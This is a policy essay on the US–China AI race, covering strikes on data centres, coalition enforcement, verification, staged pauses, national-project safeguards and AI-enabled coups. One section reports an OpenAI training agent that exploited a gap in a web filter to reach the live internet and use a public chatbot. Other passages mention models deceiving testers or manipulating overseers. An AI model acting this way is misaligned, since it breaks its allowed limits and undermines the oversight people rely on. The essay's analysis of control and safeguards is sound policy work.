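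Even if A had a right to start fighting, it would have to follow the rules on how to fight. A may attack only military objectives, and a commercial data centre qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The same building may run systems for hospitals and banks. Its engineers are civilians, so A could not lawfully target them, even though their knowledge may be harder to replace than the chips.

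### Stokes's proposal to study strikes on China

Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, brought the idea of strikes into mainstream policy debate in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would then face. One of its nine recommendations is that Washington rehearse when and how it would act to keep China from building AGI.

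The press concentrated on bombing, which the executive summary does not mention. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) ("'Utterly reckless': US think tank proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres"), a Chinese-language commentary, says that Stokes listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military measures, including preventive strikes on the data centres that would train a Chinese AGI. Stokes had in mind a surprise breakthrough that put China ahead. At an online event a week after publication, he said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

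Stokes does not recommend an attack now and calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to end in war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*, an article on the French site Developpez.com.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, objected that strikes could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack data centres over how China might use them in future. The Chinese commentary quotes Hartung and adds that technological competition does not justify war. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not government policy, but says that discussing strikes publicly is itself harmful.

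Hartung's objection is a convincing argument against a strike, but a less convincing one against studying the option. Officials who had worked through the targets, the intelligence and the likely Chinese response might well conclude that a strike would fail, and it would be better to learn this before a crisis. However, Chinese planners read CNAS reports, and a published American interest in bombing data centres gives them a reason to put theirs underground.

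The report also weakens the case for the strikes it wants Washington to consider. It argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might sometimes fail. If so, the United States would still have time for other responses after China reached AGI first, and a strike would not be a last resort. Stokes also writes mainly about strategic competition, in which the United States would go on building the same technology. That scenario corresponds to the column of zeros in the table, unless American AGI would be much safer than China's.

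### Enforcement by a coalition

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, set out a different basis for force in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more efficient, because the computing power needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer would need less than 1% as much after five years.

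The plan treats states that stay outside as follows:

1. The coalition offers them reasons to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.
2. It denies them AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Members may spy on their AI projects and share what they find, but have no duty to.
3. It puts diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions on any state that works towards superintelligence.
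4. If these fail, members may take "Protective Actions".

*Article XII*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, the book that inspired the draft, defines these actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Members need credible evidence, must act proportionately and must use force only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may not annex territory or change a government. They must publish their reasons and their conditions for stopping, and must stop once the threat has gone. A council that initially consists of the United States and China reviews each action afterwards.

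Scher and colleagues reject racing ahead while slowing opponents because they think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so an American one would be as unacceptable as a Chinese one. Under their plan, the United States would give up its lead, and coalition members would accept the limits they impose on others. The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently. An attack would then protect a ban that also binds the attacker, whereas a country with a national project would attack to clear the way for its own system. The first and last columns of the invented example show this difference.

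The moral difference is real, but it does not make the attacks lawful. The draft justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 and calls them "pre-emptive". But it would let members act against a state that "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing" superintelligence. Since only research is imminent in that case, the attack would be preventive in the usual sense. The draft's rule on civilians is also too weak. It requires members to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", while the law of war forbids excessive civilian harm whatever the mission requires.

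Members promise not to treat Protective Actions as provocations, but under the law of treaties that promise cannot bind a state that did not make it. If the coalition bombed an outsider's data centre, that state would keep its full right of self-defence, and its allies could help it. An outsider might also fairly object to the rules themselves, because a poorer country would have to give up training a model like DeepSeek-R1 while American and Chinese companies continued to use the more powerful models they already had.

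Supporters can reply that a state building superintelligence imposes a risk of death on everyone else, who never consented either. This is a good reply if the danger is as great as Scher and colleagues believe. But the coalition itself would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and a state outside it that doubted the danger would have no vote.

The Security Council could partly solve the problem, because every UN member has already agreed to obey its binding decisions. In 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, including states that had never signed the relevant treaties. If the United States and China were both in the coalition, a similar resolution on superintelligence would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. If China refused to join, it could veto the resolution, and an American attack on its data centres would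 have no better legal basis than before.

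## What a leading state can do alone besides racing or using force

A leading state whose rival refuses every agreement can still reduce the danger without trying to dominate anyone. It can publish safety research, regulate its own companies, develop ways to check compliance with a future agreement, and make offers that would leave it little worse off if the rival ignored them. Some of these steps are worth taking even if the rival never reciprocates.

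### Publishing safety research

No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every state has a reason to give away what it learns about alignment, as the United States did with nuclear locks. They contrast this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step alone and the least cautious one decides for everyone. With sharing, a single state that solved alignment could make every other state's AI safer.

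Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader has a 60% chance of building superintelligence first and, if it does, a 10% risk of losing control of it. The rival has a 40% chance of being first, with a 30% risk of losing control. The total risk is 18%. If the leader publishes a method that halves the rival's risk, the total falls to 12%. Even if publishing made the rival certain to win, the total would be only 15%. A government that cared only about loss of control should publish, while one that also feared a rival's victory would have to weigh the added safety against any help that publishing gave the rival.

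The main worry is that safety research can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI do what people want. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. The method also helped turn clumsy text predictors into ChatGPT, whose success sped up the whole industry. If the published method in the example also sped up development enough to add five percentage points to each side's risk, the total risk would be 17%, and nearly all the benefit would be gone.

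A government should therefore be readier to publish its tests for deception, the containment flaws it finds and accounts of accidents than training methods that make models more obedient, since obedient models are also more useful to an army. It should also try to develop safety methods that add little expense or training time. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo compares safety measures to seat belts and airbags, which add to the price of a car. A hostile rival will probably adopt a method that adds no expense or delay, but it may ignore one that doubles the length of a training run.

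Better defences would help even if the rival ignored all the published research. Fixing software flaws and detecting new viruses early protect a country no matter who builds the dangerous system. Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against. That is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but it is hardly an argument against funding more of it.

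### Regulating at home first

By July 2026 Kokotajlo thought the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match the rules. According to the summary published with the interview, Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work. The table below shows how long a six-month American lead would last, assuming both countries normally advance at the same speed.

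| Share of Chinese progress that depends on current American work | If the United States halves its speed | If the United States stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20% | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| 60% | 30 months | 15 months |

The real figures could be lower, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American work already made public, or higher, because China would have less left to copy as it caught up. Nobody has measured the share well, and a government that assumed it was large could lose its lead much sooner than it expected.

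The usual objection to domestic limits is that they give away the country's lead. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes Trump rejecting calls to slow down: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot."

Some rules would shrink the lead less than this suggests. One proposal in the interview summary would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. If a leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor, as Parrack estimates, the 20% it could use for research would equal 70% of the Chinese company's total. To do more research than the American company, the Chinese company would have to use over 70% of its computing power, which would leave little for paying customers.

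U.S. rules on AI would protect Americans from American AI even if China never matched them. Kokotajlo points out that a country's own nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, whereas he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions. If he is right, a leading state gains a great deal from slowing down alone. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% will see much less benefit in slowing down, though the state would lose just as much of its lead.

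### Developing verification before there is an agreement

Barnett and Scher want governments to build their "Off Switch" for AI development well before anyone agrees to use it. They argue that even people who doubt a halt is necessary should want the option.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests giving the technical work on verification to one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Sandia, for example, already works on remote sensing and verification. Its researchers could study how to recognise a forbidden training run from a site's electricity use, or how to find an undeclared data centre from a distance. They could also work with Nvidia on chips with built-in controls. Verification technology is less sensitive than the models themselves, so the team could work outside the main AI project, with looser security clearance requirements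 and foreign partners.

The interview summary estimates the cost at perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion site. The time saved is more valuable, because if leaders agree to a halt only after a frightening accident, they will not want to wait another year while engineers invent the meters.

Much of this work would be useful without China's consent. Remote sensing could show American intelligence how much computing power China was using, and meters in American data centres could help enforce American rules. Built-in chip controls would be less useful, because China would not put American controls on Huawei's chips. Chinese inspectors would also distrust devices that only Americans had designed. The United States could publish the designs and let Chinese engineers build their own versions, which would be an easy way to show that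 it wanted an agreement.

### Making offers in stages

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rivals to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond. The first side keeps enough strength to defend itself and makes larger concessions only if the other reciprocates.

Pauses in nuclear testing have both succeeded and failed. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. But the same three countries had stopped testing in 1958 under an informal moratorium with no inspections, and the Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with a large series of tests it had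 prepared in advance. A state that pauses alone therefore has to watch its rival and stay ready to resume.

The United States could start by metering its largest data centres and publishing the results. It could then announce that it would limit its companies to half their normal pace for three months, and extend the limit if China installed similar meters. If China ignored the offer and continued at full speed, the United States would lose at most a month and a half of its lead. That loss would be tolerable with a seven-month lead, but it would be half of a three-month lead. In later stages, the United States could loosen export controls in exchange for inspections.

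Kokotajlo imagines a similar process of constant adjustment. He compares it to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials of the two hostile states planned together every day while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But that alliance had a common enemy from the start, whereas a staged offer has to work without one if the rival is not worried about loss of control.

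### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI recently paused its most advanced work without waiting for anyone else. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents was doing a search task during training, with access only to a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and most of their use with outside tools, until it had closed the gap and retested the system.

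Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*. The complete halt was probably shorter, since Condon reports that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on 25 September. It was the company's second halt in three months.

OpenAI says the halt came "at a real competitive cost" but has not published a figure. Eleven days is about an eighth of the three-month gap that Raschka measured between the best closed and open models. The halt left OpenAI with a better-contained system. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These improvements were well worth the short delay, but OpenAI was fixing a known hole in a filter, whereas nobody knows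 how long a pause would have to be to solve alignment.

The case is useful to governments mainly because it shows that a leading developer can stop and restart within days, so the short, reversible pause that a staged offer needs is practical. The case is weak evidence about how rival states would behave. OpenAI was reacting to its own accident, while a state facing a rival's refusal would have to stop before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, and a foreign government would have had to trust OpenAI's claim that it had stopped.

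The halts also did not start a wider pause. After OpenAI announced an earlier, partial halt in August, Anthropic said that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This may have been true, but any competitor can say the same. Chinese leaders could respond to an American pause with a similar claim and describe the accident as a problem with American AI.

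### The laboratories' debate about limits

Two months after the September halt, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that cautious companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

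One proposal is to measure AI progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at writing software or carrying out plans without making it better at predicting text.

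Perplexity is also a poor measure of how AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, even though those models could do hardly any human jobs. The two companies would probably do better to base a limit on several tests of dangerous abilities. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this, because they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

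An agreement among American laboratories would reduce racing within the United States even if China ignored it. The government could strengthen the agreement by writing its limits into law, so that no American company gained by leaving. But a foreign government cannot measure a secret model's perplexity from outside, and a company could show inspectors a weaker copy. The proposal would therefore do little to help a government check on a rival.

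### Making a national project less dangerous

A government that starts a national project can still choose how to run it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a project is a good idea, but proposes three priorities for making one safer. The project should keep testing how hard alignment is, keep the option of giving up rapid development, and plan from the start for what happens after it succeeds. The plan should be to use any decisive advantage without violence and leave rivals their sovereignty. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

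The report then recommends seven safety features:

1. **Rapid reporting.** Staff report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings go straight to the president.
2. **Rules for pausing.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once, as any worker on a Toyota production line can. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people.
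3. **A board with legal powers.** Congress gives a civilian board of technical experts the authority to approve or forbid the training and internal use of major models.
4. **Auditors and risk monitors.** One team checks that the project follows its rules, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as a stolen model or a threatened attack.
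6. **A verification project.** It develops the means to check a future agreement.
7. **A plan for automated research.** It limits what AI systems may do when they carry out AI research, with closer supervision as the research speeds up.

Some of the details come from older emergency systems. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a network for urgent intelligence, and within a year it had cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. The person who carries out an order to pause would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

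The board is the feature that matters most if a rival is racing. The technical staff would have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the next step was safe, before training a model, using it internally or giving it new powers. The board could approve it only by a supermajority. But Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a system far more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, also treats full safety cases as a goal not yet reached.

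A project that took this rule seriously might soon have to stop, perhaps for years. If the president believed that China was three months behind, the board would come under heavy pressure to accept a weaker argument. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A national project has no domestic competitors, but a foreign rival can create the same pressure. The board's standards therefore need to be set in law before the project begins, when nobody yet knows which model they will delay.

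### When the project should stop

Barnett and Scher list seven challenges that an American project would have to meet, and they propose research on how it could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. Five of the challenges suggest conditions for stopping. The warning signs below are illustrations.

| Challenge | Warning sign | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lead | A rival repeatedly steals the project's models | Stop advancing until security improves |
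| Avoiding war | A rival prepares to attack the project | Pause and offer inspections |
| Keeping control of the AI | Models deceive their testers and nobody can reliably prevent it | Stop, whatever the rival does |
| Turning the lead into a decisive advantage | Planners find no way to use it without a war | Give up the attempt and negotiate |
| Preventing a seizure of power | Leaders go around the board or keep abilities to themselves | Suspend their access and inform Congress |

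The third case is the hardest for a government to accept, because stopping seems to let the rival win. But if the project cannot control its own system, finishing it adds a second source of catastrophe without removing the first. Officials who want to continue because they believe their methods are safer than the rival's should have to provide evidence, since everyone in a race tends to think their own side is the careful one.

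A project that stopped could form the core of an effort to verify a halt. It would already have most of the country's advanced chips at known sites, and its engineers would know what a forbidden training run looks like. It could seal its most capable models, meter its data centres and invite the rival to check. If the rival refused, the project could still keep its work at a safer level, improve its security and watch for signs that the rival was catching up. The rival would have good reason to doubt that the halt would last, because a government that kept its chips, staff and saved models could restart within days.

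### Keeping leaders from using the project to seize power

Good safety procedures would not stop a president from using a perfectly obedient AI against political opponents. Kokotajlo observes that nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics, but superintelligence would be useful for nearly everything, including winning power at home. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly sets this problem aside, but would limit the board to technical safety questions to keep it from becoming a second centre of power.

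The agencies that the report uses as models for appointing the board offer some protection against control by the president's party. The president would nominate the members and the Senate would confirm them. At one of these agencies, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, no more than three of the five members may belong to one party. If an AI board followed that rule and required four votes for major decisions, the president's party could not approve a dangerous model alone. But this works only if the president cannot dismiss members for voting no. In June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of the report's models.

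Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the danger more directly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check, especially if the systems obeyed one leader, had secret loyalties or were available only to a small group. Their remedies include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems, so that Congress and the courts could use AI as capable as the president's. A state could take all these steps without a rival's cooperation, although wider access would make the systems somewhat easier to steal.

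Hadshar and Davidson compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the Western laboratories would end the race among them, but it might make China race harder. A single project would be easier to guard, but it would be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson found the overall effect on racing and security unclear. They found it clearer that merging would concentrate power, because a single project would have no domestic rival to check it. They tentatively concluded that centralising would probably do more harm than good. OpenAI also says in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power, though OpenAI would lose its independence in a merger.

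A government can get some of the benefits of a single project without merging the country's AI laboratories. It could require every laboratory to pause at the same thresholds, and it could help them all guard against spies. The laboratories could then slow down together without falling behind one another, and no single official would command all of the country's most powerful AI.
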